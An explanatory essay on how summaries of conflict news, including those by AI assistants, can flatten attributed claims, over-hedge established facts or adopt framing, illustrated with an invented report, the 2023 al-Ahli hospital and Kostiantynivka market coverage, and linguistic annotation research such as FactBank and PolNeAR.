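# Teaching AI assistants to separate reported fact from embedded interpretation in conflict news

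## Events, claims and framing in a war report

A war report combines events that the reporter saw or that nobody disputes with claims from an army, a ministry or a witness, often passed on before anyone could check them. Its wording can also favour one interpretation of what happened. Many people now get such reports through AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that find and summarise articles on request. A good summary lets someone who reads nothing else distinguish what happened from what somebody said happened. An assistant can fail by stating a claim as fact or, just as badly, by casting doubt on something that is beyond dispute.

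Journalists, linguists and computer scientists have worked on this problem using overlapping but slightly different vocabularies. A small example is the easiest way to define the terms.

### An invented report

The town of Talmera does not exist, and neither does the newspaper in which these five sentences appear:

> (1) A missile hit the covered market in Talmera on Tuesday morning, in front of two reporters for this newspaper. (2) The health ministry said 40 people died. (3) The army said it had fired at a rebel command post beneath the market. (4) The newspaper could not verify either account. (5) The army has punished Talmera since rebels took the town in March.

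| Sentence | Kind | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Event | Two reporters saw it |
| 2 | Attributed claim | The ministry's word |
| 3 | Attributed claim | The army's word |
| 4 | Hedge | The newspaper's account of what it failed to check |
| 5 | Framing, in the verb "punished" | The writer's reading of the army's motive |

A *claim* is a statement that something is the case, made by an identifiable person, body or outlet. Calling a statement a claim here does not imply that it is doubtful. The *attribution* is the words that tell the reader whose claim it is, such as "the health ministry said". A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "reportedly" or "may have", and most hedges are much shorter than sentence 4. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, describe hedges as words that reduce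 a writer's commitment to the truth of a statement.

*Verification status* is how far anyone has checked a claim by a given date: unverified, disputed, confirmed or refuted. On Tuesday both claims about Talmera are unverified. Neither is disputed, because nobody has contradicted either one. They also don't contradict each other, since a missile could hit a command post and kill 40 people in the market above it.

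In sentence 2, the newspaper vouches only for the event that the ministry spoke, not for what the ministry said. Linguists describe this difference using the term *stance*, the position a speaker or text takes towards a claim or target: for, against or neutral. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (2022) gives a real example with the same structure, in which the magazine Congressional Quarterly suggests that the US senator Mitch McConnell made a statement but stays uncommitted on what he said.

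### Three summaries

Suppose a reader asks an assistant for the gist. Here is one possible answer:

> An army strike on a rebel command post under Talmera's market killed 40 people on Tuesday.

This is *flattening*, which means restating an attributed or uncertain claim as plain fact. The summary drops "the health ministry said", "the army said" and "could not verify". It doesn't favor one side, since it accepts both the ministry's toll and the army's justification. The justification is easier to miss because "killed 40 people" looks like an assertion, while the command post appears in a noun phrase, with no verb to make a reader ask who says so.

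A second answer goes wrong the other way:

> A missile strike reportedly hit a market in Talmera on Tuesday. The health ministry said 40 people died, and the army said it had fired at a rebel command post beneath the market. The newspaper could not verify either account.

The first sentence uses "alleged" and "reportedly" to describe an explosion that two reporters watched, but the rest is fine. This is *over-hedging*, which means presenting an established fact as if it were disputed or merely alleged. Under the Associated Press guidance described in Writing Explained's *AP Style Allege*, writers should not apply "alleged" to an event that certainly took place when the only dispute is over who took part. "He allegedly attended the meeting" is correct, and "He attended the alleged meeting" is wrong. Recasens and colleagues treat casting doubt on what is generally accepted and taking for granted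 what is not as two directions of the same bias.

A good summary differs from the over-hedged one by very little:

> A missile hit a market in Talmera on Tuesday. The health ministry said 40 people died, and the army said it had fired at a rebel command post beneath the market. The newspaper could not verify either account.

It has 38 words and the flattened version has 16, which is one reason shortening a text tends to remove its sources and expressions of doubt.

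### Verbs that attribute and judge

A report can write that a ministry "said", "claimed" or "admitted" that 40 people died, and each verb gives the reader a different impression. A journalism textbook from Oxford University Press calls "claimed" and "admitted" especially troublesome. "Claimed" suggests that the remark is controversial and possibly wrong, while "admitted" suggests that the source has conceded a point or confessed to an error or crime. "Admitted" also makes readers more likely to believe the statement, because people do not normally admit to things that never happened. Some verbs, which linguists call factive, go further and presuppose that what follows them is true. "The ministry revealed that 40 people died" therefore presents the deaths to the reader as fact.

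The standard advice is to write "said". Style guides differ a little on when "claimed" is acceptable. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* allows it for a statement that nobody has verified or that may be false. The Associated Press entry that Hare (2016) reproduces is narrower, and reserves it for an assertion that is open to question in a story that also gives the other side. Its example is "Pro-government forces claimed they seized the town, but rebels denied it." "Said" is safe under both tests. A writer could also use "claimed" for both statements about Talmera under Chicago's test, but neither statement quite qualifies under the Associated Press test because nobody has denied them.

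Mixing "said" and "claimed" is hard to defend under either rule. "The ministry said 40 people died, and the army claimed it had fired at a command post" favours the ministry without stating anything false, and swapping the verbs would favour the army. Maggio observes in *claim (v.)*, an entry in a guide to fair language, that whether people are described as "saying" or "claiming" something often depends on whether they belong to a favoured group. A simple check on any summary of a conflict is to exchange the speakers and see whether the verbs still look right.

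### Framing

Sentence 5 is different because it uses the verb "punished" without attributing it to anyone. The usual starting point for analysing such wording is *Framing* (Entman, 1993). "Framing essentially involves selection and salience," Entman writes. To frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Writers can make information more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy.

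"Punished" does two of those things at once. It supplies a cause (the army strikes Talmera *because* the rebels took it) and a judgement (the townspeople are suffering for it). If the underlying fact is repeated shelling, "shelled" would state it and leave the motive open. Similarly, Recasens and colleagues cite "liberated" and "captured" for Israeli forces taking the eastern half of Jerusalem, and "murdered" and "killed", where "murdered" adds that the killing was unlawful and premeditated.

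An assistant that copies "punished" into its summary presents the newspaper's framing as fact. It can drop the word, as the good summary does, or say whose description it is. Adding "in an apparent war crime", a judgement that isn't in the article, is *editorialization*. Even if the judgement is sound, the reader would wrongly suppose that the newspaper had made it.

A report can frame events without using loaded words. The headlines "Forty dead in Talmera market, ministry says" and "Army says it fired at rebel command post in Talmera" are both attributed and accurate, but a person who sees only the second would not learn that anyone may have died. Entman holds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He points to American coverage before the 1991 war with Iraq, in which the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians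 argued over these two options and journalists reported the argument. The frame did not include negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. He therefore warns that journalists can follow all the rules of "objective" reporting and still convey one dominant frame.

Entman wants news to make two or more interpretations equally salient. That is reasonable for Talmera on Tuesday, when nobody has checked anything, but not once the evidence is in, because giving a refuted account the same prominence as a confirmed one is a form of over-hedging. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience.

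### Faithfulness and truth

A summary can agree with its source and still be wrong about the world. Researchers who work on automatic summarization therefore distinguish *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source, from truth, which is agreement with what happened and which they often call factuality. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, define a hallucination as any stretch of a summary that the source document does not support. They call it intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. Either kind can be true. In their example, a machine-written summary of a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London correctly adds the year of the election, 2016, which the article never mentions. Researchers still compare summaries with their source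 documents, for instance in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026).

In the Talmera case, whether a summary is faithful to the article doesn't depend on whether the toll is correct. If investigators later establish that 27 people died, "The health ministry said 40 people died" was still a faithful summary on Tuesday, and it is still true that the ministry said so. If they instead count exactly 40, the flattened "killed 40 people" happens to be true, but it was still unfaithful because the article gave the number only on the ministry's word.

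Flattening is closest to intrinsic hallucination. Every name and number in the flattened summary comes from the article, so a check only for invented names and numbers would pass it.

Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge if these are correct and improve the summary, though they note that the field has no consensus on the point. Such additions are easier to justify in a sports report, where context helps and is easy to look up, than in war news, where a model's background knowledge may include someone's claim from last month, restated as fact. But strict faithfulness to a source can also mislead readers. If independent investigators confirm the toll on Friday, an assistant that keeps repeating Tuesday's "could not verify" is faithful to its source but out of date, so verification status should be reported with its date.

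### Why war makes this hard

In a war, unlike in most news, the parties often decide whether a reporter can go and look. Lonsdorf (2026) reported in *Three years on, Israel still bars foreign journalists from entering Gaza* that Israel still did not allow foreign media independent access three years after the war began. Palestinian journalists do report from inside Gaza. The dispute before Israel's High Court is about whether foreign reporters can enter without a military escort, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign journalists still cannot enter Gaza without military escort, Israel says*. The state cites continuing security risks and points to the escorted visits it has allowed. The Foreign Press Association responds that an escorted visit cannot replace a reporter's freedom to choose where to go, whom to interview and what to investigate.

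Some questions remain open for the same reason. After a blast killed Ukrainian prisoners of war in the Olenivka penal colony, UN investigators examined video and photographs from the destroyed barracks but could not determine the precise weapon or where it came from. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the investigators called on Moscow to let independent monitors in.

Early accounts also change, sometimes in parts the writer did not hedge. On 6 September 2023 a missile hit a busy market in Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian-held town in eastern Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelenskiy blamed "Russian terrorists". The same day UN News, in *Ukraine* (2023), wrote that Russian attacks, including the one on the market, had "reportedly" caused dozens of civilian deaths and injuries. UN News hedged the casualties but stated Russian responsibility as fact.

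The casualty figures then barely changed. The next morning, the open-source Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Sept. 6–7, 2023 (as of 9 a.m.)* reported 16 dead and 33 injured. Two weeks later, Check Your Fact's *Who Is Responsible For A Sept. 6 Missile On A Ukrainian Market?* (2023) reported at least 17 dead and 32 wounded. The dispute was over responsibility. On 19 September, the New York Times wrote that missile fragments, satellite imagery, witness accounts and security footage strongly suggested that an errant Ukrainian air defence missile was responsible.

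Ukraine and Russia each had a reason to blame the other, and RFE/RL's *NYT Says 'Evidence Suggests' Ukrainian Missile Misfire To Blame For Market Tragedy* records both reactions. Ukraine's security service rejected the finding and said that fragments from the scene identified the missile as a Russian S-300. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman used the finding to argue that Kyiv should be disarmed, and named a specific Ukrainian missile without offering evidence. An honest summary written that week would state the explosion and the deaths as fact, call the missile's origin disputed, and say what evidence each party cited.

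A claim stated without its attribution can also keep appearing after news casts doubt on it. Reuters' *Evidence suggests errant Ukrainian missile hit busy market* (2023) appeared with a file photograph, supplied by Ukraine's interior ministry, whose caption still described "the site of a Russian military strike". An assistant that reads the whole page takes in both the article's attributed account and the caption's unattributed one.

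Confirming a claim takes work that no one can do on the day of the event. According to OHCHR (2023), staff of the UN human rights office visited the Ukrainian village of Hroza on 7 and 10 October 2023, after an attack on a funeral reception there. They inspected the site, interviewed 35 people (27 of them residents), and asked independent military experts about the weapon remnants. The office included a finding only where it had "reasonable grounds to believe" it, meaning that an ordinarily prudent observer would reach the same conclusion from the verified information. A careful summary of a confirmed claim can therefore state who confirmed it and by what standard.

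## The Al-Ahli hospital headlines and newsroom rules for attribution

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, a munition exploded in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where many civilians were sheltering from Israeli strikes. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and said hundreds of people had died. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group aligned with Hamas. Six days later, the New York Times said in an editors' note that it regretted how it had first presented the news, although every main headline on its homepage that afternoon had named a source.

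### The headlines, hour by hour

For Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023), Joshua Benton reconstructed the afternoon's coverage from copies of the Times homepage saved by the Internet Archive. The newspaper's live blog first mentioned the explosion at 1:36 p.m. New York time, reporting an Israeli strike and at least 200 deaths, citing a health ministry spokeswoman. Three minutes later it added that the Israeli military was checking the reports. The news appeared on the homepage half an hour after that.

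| New York time | Main headline | Beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| 2:09 | "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say" | The ministry's figure of at least 200 dead |
| 2:25 | The same words, across the full width of the page | The figure rises to at least 500 |
| 3:44 | "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say" | Israel urges caution |
| 4:01 | "At Least 500 Dead in Strike on Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say" | Israel's account of a misfired rocket |
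| 4:28 | "Hundreds Dead in Blast at Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say" | Each side blames the other |

"Israeli Strike" therefore led the page for nearly two hours. The table may be missing some versions, since the archive saves only about 200 copies of the page a day. Poynter (2023) quotes an early headline with different wording, "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says." An assistant that tells a reader what the Times reported that day needs to include the time of the report.

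Other newsrooms hedged different parts of the story. The New Arab's *Hundreds 'feared dead' as Israel strikes Al-Ahli hospital* hedges the deaths but states Israeli responsibility as fact. Reuters' *In deadly day for Gaza, hospital strike kills hundreds* has no attribution in its headline, but its first sentence gives both the ministry's account and Israel's. An Associated Press story that the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY ran as *Blast kills hundreds at Gaza hospital; Hamas and Israel trade blame* (2023) uses the neutral word "blast" but gives no source for the toll until the first sentence. Summaries of these headlines alone would give three different sets of facts.

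### What "Palestinian officials say" left uncovered

Without its last three words, the 2:09 headline is still a grammatical sentence, and it blames Israel. An attribution at the end of a sentence is therefore easy to lose, because a person or program looking for words to cut will find it first.

The wording misleads even when the attribution is kept. Grammatically, "Palestinian Officials Say" applies to everything before it. But "Israeli Strike" is the subject of the sentence and the deaths look like the news, so a reader can easily assume that the officials are the source only for the number of deaths and that the newspaper has confirmed the strike was Israeli. In the invented Talmera summary, the claim that there was a rebel command post also passed as fact because it was inside a noun phrase.

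Some of the smaller text on the homepage had no attribution. The secondary headline at 2:25 began "At Least 500 Dead in Gaza Attack", and a line further down read "The deadly strike on the hospital came as President Biden was preparing" to visit Israel. That line was still there at 4:01, below the new headline and Israel's denial. This is a plain case of flattening, and the editors' note does not mention it.

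Pompilio and Wittes (2023), in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected*, object to the word "strike" even without "Israeli", because it denotes an intentional attack. They point out that UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned a "strike" without saying whose, and that the World Health Organization condemned an "attack" and then immediately mentioned Israel's evacuation orders. Neither had revised the statement by 23 October. The objection is weaker for "strike" alone, since a falling rocket can strike a building by accident, but headline writers could have used "blast", which was just as short and which nobody disputed.

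The Times could have written a better headline with what it knew at 2:09, such as "Blast at Gaza Hospital; Palestinian Officials Report Hundreds Dead and Blame Israel", which is three words longer than the one it ran. This version puts the undisputed event first and uses the verbs "report" and "blame" to attribute the claims about the death toll and the cause to Palestinian officials. A summary with room for another sentence should add that nobody had verified either claim.

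It is harder to establish whether readers miss attributions. The Forward's *Gaza hospital explosion poses questions about how to report* says that many of its writer's friends remembered the Times headline as blaming Israel in the newspaper's own voice. Yotam Ophir, a communications professor at the University at Buffalo, told the writer that most people would not distinguish a statement attributed to Hamas from one with no attribution. Friends' recollections and one expert's opinion are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the complaint that followed.

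### Two newsrooms judge the same wording

In a note of 23 October, Times editors conceded that the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and failed to make clear that nobody could immediately verify them. They faulted the prominence of the claims as well as their wording, citing the headline, the news alert and social media posts. They wrote that readers got "an incorrect impression about what was known and how credible the account was." Newsroom leaders were also reviewing when to use the site's largest headlines.

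Some of the staff had made this argument on the day. Kennedy (2023), in *NYT journalists who pushed back on that botched hospital headline were overruled*, relays a Vanity Fair report, based on internal messages, that senior editors dismissed suggestions from an international editor and a junior reporter in Israel that the paper hedge. A senior news editor replied to concerns that the headline went too far with "We're attributing." According to a Poynter newsletter archived by Political Emails, the international editor answered that "putting the attribution at the end doesn't give us cover" if the claim turned out to be wrong. The editor also did not want to rest something so big on one source without having tried to verify it.

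The BBC's complaints unit reached a different conclusion about very similar wording. At around 6.25 p.m. in London, before the first Times homepage headline, the BBC sent a phone alert, then published an almost identical post on X. The post said hundreds of people were "feared dead or injured in Israeli air strike on hospital in Gaza" and attributed this to a Palestinian official only at the end. According to Tobitt's *Complaints about BBC coverage of Israel-Hamas war are not upheld*, the unit reasoned that the BBC could not yet establish who was responsible and so had "no grounds for concluding" that the posts were inaccurate.

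The unit was stricter about a live broadcast in which the correspondent Jon Donnison said it was "hard to see what else this could be" other than an Israeli air strike, given the size of the explosion. The unit accepted that viewers would have understood this as a strong suggestion rather than a verdict, but held that offering any view on responsibility with so little reliable information fell short of the BBC's standard of due accuracy. The BBC apologised for the speculation.

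The second finding is persuasive, and it applies directly to assistants, which can add a plausible inference to a summary as easily as Donnison added one to a broadcast. The first finding is less persuasive. If an attributed claim is acceptable until somebody proves it false, nearly every early report from a war would be acceptable, however misleading its emphasis. The Times asked what its readers had come to believe, which is a more useful question for anyone writing a summary.

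### What investigators later found

Human Rights Watch (2023) published its findings on 26 November. Its researchers could not visit the site, so they worked from photographs, videos, satellite images and interviews with five witnesses. They measured a crater about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, which is too small for a large air-dropped bomb. A video filmed 160 metres away recorded the sound of a motor-propelled munition. Burned cars in the hospital car park suggested that rocket propellant had ignited fuel nearby.

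They concluded that an "apparent rocket-propelled munition", of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use, had hit the grounds, and that a large air-dropped bomb was "highly unlikely". They left open who had launched it. No images of munition fragments were public. One witness said interior ministry employees had collected all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised the world would soon see the remnants, and another, Ghazi Hamad, said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water".

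News reports then stated Human Rights Watch's conclusion slightly more firmly than the organisation had. VOA (2023) wrote that, according to Human Rights Watch, the evidence suggested a misfired rocket was the likely cause. Human Rights Watch had written that misfires are frequent and that further investigation was needed to establish who launched the rocket. VOA attributed the claim to the right source, so a program that only checks whether a summary names its source would not detect the difference.

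The research group Forensic Architecture disagrees with Human Rights Watch about the cause. In October 2023 it concluded that the munition had come from the direction of Israel. In 2024 it traced the rockets in a Palestinian salvo launched shortly before the explosion and argued that all of them had burned up their fuel in flight, whereas the Human Rights Watch explanation of the fire depends on leftover propellant. Human Rights Watch held that the rockets are visible only for the first seconds after launch and that nobody can establish their later flight paths precisely.

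Some of Israel's evidence failed too. The Israeli military had cited Al Jazeera footage of a rocket exploding in the air, but a Times analysis found that the rocket came from an Israeli position and exploded about two miles from the hospital. The Associated Press, which had relied on the same footage, corrected its analysis in November and still considered a misfired Palestinian rocket the most probable cause. A summary that mentions the failed video should say that refuting it does not refute the claim that a Palestinian rocket misfired. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, still called the incident "hotly debated" in an entry last updated in October 2025.

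The death toll is also disputed. The health ministry later counted 471 killed and 342 injured. The director of al-Shifa Hospital, which received the victims, put the dead at closer to 250, and US intelligence estimated the toll at the low end of 100 to 300. Human Rights Watch could not corroborate the ministry's count. It found the number of deaths out of proportion to the visible damage and unusually high compared with the number of injured.

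The earlier figure of 500 dead seems to have come from a mistranslation of the original report of more than 500 victims, a total that included the injured. If so, headlines that cited Palestinians as saying 500 had died misreported what they had said, and hedging would not have corrected the error. The BBC's "dead or injured" was clumsier but closer to the original claim. Checking an attribution therefore means checking what the source said as well as who the source was.

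A fair short account today might read:

An explosion in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023 killed between about 100 and 471 people, depending on the estimate. Most published investigations point to a misfired Palestinian rocket. Forensic Architecture disputes this, and nobody has conclusively identified the munition.

At 4:28 that afternoon, the Times arrived at wording that said each side blamed the other. That wording was right at the time, but repeating it now without mentioning the later investigations would be over-hedging.

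### Written rules on borrowed language

The BBC's guidelines on reporting war and terror include the principle "We should not adopt other people's language as our own." *BBC defends decision not to use word 'terrorist' in Hamas reporting* (Tobitt, 2023) reproduces the passage, which the BBC sent to people who complained about its coverage of the 7 October attack on Israel. Most of the argument since then has been about one application of this principle, the rule that BBC journalists should not use "terrorist" without attribution. They should describe what happened and use specific words such as "bomber", "gunman", "kidnapper" or "militant".

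Grant Shapps, then Britain's defence secretary, called the policy "verging on disgraceful" and said it implied an equivalence between the two sides. The Board of Deputies of British Jews argued that words like "militant" failed to convey the full horror of the attack. John Simpson, a veteran BBC correspondent, replied that calling someone a terrorist means taking sides. The complaints unit told the Board that no single noun conveys such horror, perhaps not even "terrorist", and that the proper test was how the BBC had reported what Hamas did.

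That answer holds only if the reporting describes what Hamas did. A summary that shortens "gunmen killed families in their homes" to "militants clashed with residents" avoids the disputed noun but no longer reports the killings. The rule also allows plain statements of law. The UK has proscribed Hamas as a terrorist organisation, and an assistant can say so without hedging because the proscription is a matter of record, even if the word is disputed.

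The BBC has kept its rule on the word "terrorist" and enforced it against its own staff. By June 2025, its guidelines allowed the word only when quoting or citing others. That month, a presenter called Hamas "the terror group". The JC quotes the finding of the BBC's complaints unit, which saw no material difference between "terror group" and "terrorist group". Arab News' *BBC criticizes news presenter for calling Hamas a 'terror group'* (2025) notes that pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian groups have both accused the broadcaster of bias.

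The Associated Press entry on "claimed", described earlier, gives a usable test for statements that the parties dispute. Once Israel had denied responsibility, a writer could say that the ministry "claimed" an Israeli strike, provided the story also gave Israel's account. By the same reasoning, a writer could say that Israel "claimed" a misfire, since Islamic Jihad denied it.

Casualty figures from a single source are a different problem, because often no second count exists. On 25 October 2023 the French newspaper Le Monde admitted that it had not been cautious enough about al-Ahli. It promised to remind readers regularly that it could not verify some news from Gaza, especially casualty figures. Such a reminder is accurate when reporters cannot get in, but editors can end up adding it out of habit to figures that somebody has since confirmed.

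### "Hamas-run health ministry"

Le Monde also promised to make clear that Hamas controls the ministry. Some editors at the Times had wanted the same thing on the day because they thought "Palestinian officials" was too vague without a mention of Hamas. The Associated Press wrote "the Hamas-run Health Ministry" in the first sentence of its story and "the Gaza Health Ministry" in the second paragraph.

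Defenders of the label say readers should know who controls the figures. Hamas was a party to the war and had an obvious interest in who was blamed for the explosion. "Palestinian" can also be ambiguous. The Reuters story quotes a second health minister, Mai Alkaila, who served in the Palestinian Authority, the separate government based in the West Bank. She accused Israel of a massacre.

Critics answer that the label "Hamas-run", though accurate, works as a warning, and that journalists attach such labels to only one side's institutions. A reader who sees it before every death toll learns to discount the toll, even if no one has found an error in it. Defenders can reply that "the Israeli military" already identifies a party to the war, whereas "health ministry" sounds neutral. That is a fair reason to use the label at first mention in an article, but it does not justify repeating it each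 time, or omitting Israel's interest when an Israeli spokesman gives a figure.

Part of this dispute can be measured. In *From 'Israeli strikes' to 'Hamas-run'*, Overton (2026) analysed 26,838 headlines on the BBC's YouTube videos for Action on Armed Violence, a group that monitors explosive weapons. He compared how often the headlines named Israel, Iran or Russia as the attacker, and examined when the BBC used labels such as "Hamas-run" for the institutions reporting deaths. These counts need careful interpretation, because an institution may deserve a label more often when the audience doesn't know who controls it.

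A health ministry can count bodies, but it has no special knowledge of which munition fell. The sentence "The Hamas-run health ministry said an Israeli air strike killed 500 people" attributes both the death toll and its cause to the ministry, which encourages readers to accept or reject the two claims together. An assistant should separate them and give the evidence for each.

The same care applies to the ministry's figures for the whole war, which are separate from its count for one night. The Human Rights Watch report that questioned in detail the figure of 471 deaths at al-Ahli also gave a total of 14,800 deaths in Gaza up to 23 November 2023, "according to local authorities in Gaza", and raised no objection to it. A summary that extended the doubts about al-Ahli to that total would attribute to Human Rights Watch a judgement it had not made.

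## Research on detecting claims, sources, stance and framing

Linguists have treated whether "Palestinian Officials Say" covers the word "Israeli" in a headline as a question with an answer. Since the 2000s they have divided the reading of a news report into small tasks (who is speaking, how sure that speaker is, which words make up the claim) and asked trained people to label each sentence for each task. Researchers use the labelled texts to train and test programs. The labels also show how often careful readers agree, and a program can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

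### How certain, and according to whom

FactBank, one of the earliest of these datasets, gives each event a separate label for every source with a view of it, starting with the author. Saurí and Pustejovsky illustrate the need for this in *From structure to interpretation* with a sentence about a Russian newspaper: "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy." Izvestiya presents the leaders as certain that everything was OK but is itself certain that it was not, while the sentence's author is uncommitted.

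Sauri and Pustejovsky's *FactBank 1.0* (2009) is a public release of 208 newswire and broadcast news reports, with events labeled by whether the source says they happened and how certain the source is. Some labels combine a degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) with whether the event happened. Others cover a source who doesn't know or doesn't commit. Annotators applied the labels to 8,837 events.

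Annotators chose a label by testing how a sentence could continue. "He probably died" can be followed by "but it is also possible that the kidnappers kept him alive", so the death is less than certain. A flat statement that hotels are thirty percent full can't be followed by "but it is possible that they aren't". When the author doesn't commit to a claim, the text can go on to confirm or contradict it. "The health ministry said 40 people died" can be followed by "and hospital records confirm it" or "but hospital records show 27". The flattened summary of the Talmera report, that the strike killed 40 people, can be followed only by the first. An editor can run this test on any summary without special software.

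Saurí and Pustejovsky found high agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, a score that discounts agreement expected from guessing and equals 1 when annotators always agree. On samples of 30 to 40 per cent of the events, kappa was 0.88 for spotting the words that introduce a source, 0.95 for identifying the source and 0.82 for choosing the certainty label. A comparable project that sorted statements into five levels of certainty had reached only 0.15, or 0.41 with stricter instructions. Part of the reason may be that it is easier to judge how certain something is according to a particular source than when no source is specified.

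The disagreements are just as useful, because about two thirds of those that Saurí and Pustejovsky examined came from ambiguous sentences. One common problem was how far an attribution reaches. In "Authorities want to question the unidentified woman who allegedly traveled with Kopp", followed by an attribution to an investigator, the investigator may be the source for the whole sentence or only for the claim that she traveled with Kopp. Another was information inside a descriptive phrase. When political consultants talk about the killing of a doctor "who performed abortions", readers can't be sure whether the newspaper or the consultants vouch for that description.

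Both problems occur in the first Times headline about al-Ahli. Saying "We're attributing" is a weak defence if linguistics students with written guidelines disagree about sentences like these.

### One sentence, three points of view

Official accounts of a war often repeat what someone else said. Suppose the newspaper in the invented Talmera report had added, "The minister said witnesses had reported that a second missile hit the market." FactBank's scheme would assign the following labels.

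| Event | The newspaper | The minister | The witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister spoke | Certain | | |
| Witnesses made a report | Uncommitted | Certain | |
| A second missile hit | Uncommitted | Uncommitted | Certain |

Neither "true" nor "false" is a good label for the second missile. Labelling it true accepts the witnesses' account, and labelling it false contradicts everyone. An "unknown" label would describe the newspaper's position correctly but record nothing else. "The minister said witnesses had invented a second missile" would also be labelled "unknown", even though the minister now denies the strike.

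The table also shows a mistake that a quick check would miss. "The minister said a second missile hit the market" names a real source who did speak, but it presents the minister as asserting the strike rather than passing on a report from witnesses. If the witnesses turn out to be wrong, the summary wrongly attributes their error to the minister.

Much of the later research dropped this detail. In *Neural models of factuality*, Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018) followed what was by then common practice and used only FactBank's labels for the author. This makes training simpler and lets researchers combine datasets, but a program trained that way learns only that the newspaper is uncommitted about the second missile, not who is committed.

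Another objection to FactBank is that readers don't go by wording alone. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, studied the worst errors of programs built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. "Remember" normally presupposes that the remembered thing happened, yet readers gave one event that "a witness" remembered an average rating of only 1 on a scale from -3 to 3. They probably doubted whether a witness's memory amounts to fact. In other cases, readers took a reported event as factual because of the surrounding text or the speaker's authority.

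The textual labels are the safer guide for a summary. A model that presents a general's claim as more reliable than a witness's adds a judgement the article didn't make, and readers disagree sharply about whom to trust in a war.

### Source, cue and content

The standard scheme for finding attributions divides each one into three parts: the *source*, the *content* attributed to it, and the *cue* that links them, such as "said" or "according to". Pareti (2016) applied this scheme in PARC 3.0, a corpus of around 20,000 attributions. In one of its sentences, "The Maidenform name 'is part of American pop culture,' says Joan Sinopoli", Sinopoli is the source, "says" is the cue and the rest is the content.

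PARC's annotators missed many attributions. For *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, Newell, Margolin and Ruths had new annotators mark 56 of its articles again. By their adjusted estimate, the original annotations covered only 41.8 per cent of the attributions the new annotators marked, while the new annotators found 94.2 per cent of PARC's. Some of the extra markings were mistaken, but most were genuine in the four articles examined more closely. The original annotators had missed attributions with unusual cues in particular, and a program trained on such data learns to miss them too.

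The PolNeAR corpus contains 1,008 articles about the 2016 US presidential candidates, plus 20 for quality control, from seven publishers ranging from the New York Times to Breitbart. Annotators agreed on whether an attribution was present 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for PARC. Their agreement on the exact label of each word was 75.4 per cent on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Under PolNeAR's guidelines, the source in "Shell's press release boasted exceptional earnings" is Shell, because a company, unlike a document, can be held responsible. The same rule would make the health ministry, rather than "a statement", the source of a casualty figure.

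Most of the word-level disagreement was about where the source ends. For example, if an article cites a man called Miller and adds that he is retired from a nuclear plant, it may be unclear whether that description is part of the source. Under the guidelines, the source includes whatever readers need to identify him, but Newell and colleagues admit that attempts to make this clearer have failed. Newsrooms have the same difficulty with "Hamas-run health ministry".

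PolNeAR averages one attribution every 32 words, or roughly 23 per article. A 100-word summary with the same density would contain about three. A program could therefore find every attribution in an article without identifying which ones a reader needs.

PolNeAR leaves out attributions inside other attributions because Newell and colleagues wanted to study how journalists use sources, and journalists are more responsible for their own reporting than for what their sources pass on. That choice is reasonable for election coverage, but in war coverage it would leave out the witnesses a minister cites. PolNeAR is still the best available test of whether a program can find ordinary attributions, and researchers have since used it to test both word lists and language models.

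A correctly marked attribution can also misreport its source, as headlines about al-Ahli apparently did when they changed "500 victims" to "500 dead". Newell, Schang and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Verifiability of Attributions in News Text*, therefore treated it as a separate task to judge whether anyone could confirm or deny that an attribution matches its source. This is easy to do for a minister's televised statement, but usually not possible when the source is only "an official".

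### Claims worth checking, and who supports them

Fact-checkers have far more statements than they have time to check. ClaimBuster, a project at the University of Texas at Arlington, labelled more than 23,000 sentences from US presidential debates as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or worth checking. In the Talmera example, "Our hearts are with the families" would be non-factual, "The market opens on Tuesdays" would be factual but unimportant, and "40 people died" would be worth checking.

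The CheckThat! labs, annual competitions held since 2018 at the European evaluation forum CLEF, took up the same task and later added others. One task in the 2025 edition was to rewrite a rambling social media post as a single short, checkable statement. This helps fact-checkers, who need to know what to look up, but it is bad practice for summarizers because the obvious way to shorten "residents think the army may have hit the market" is "the army hit the market".

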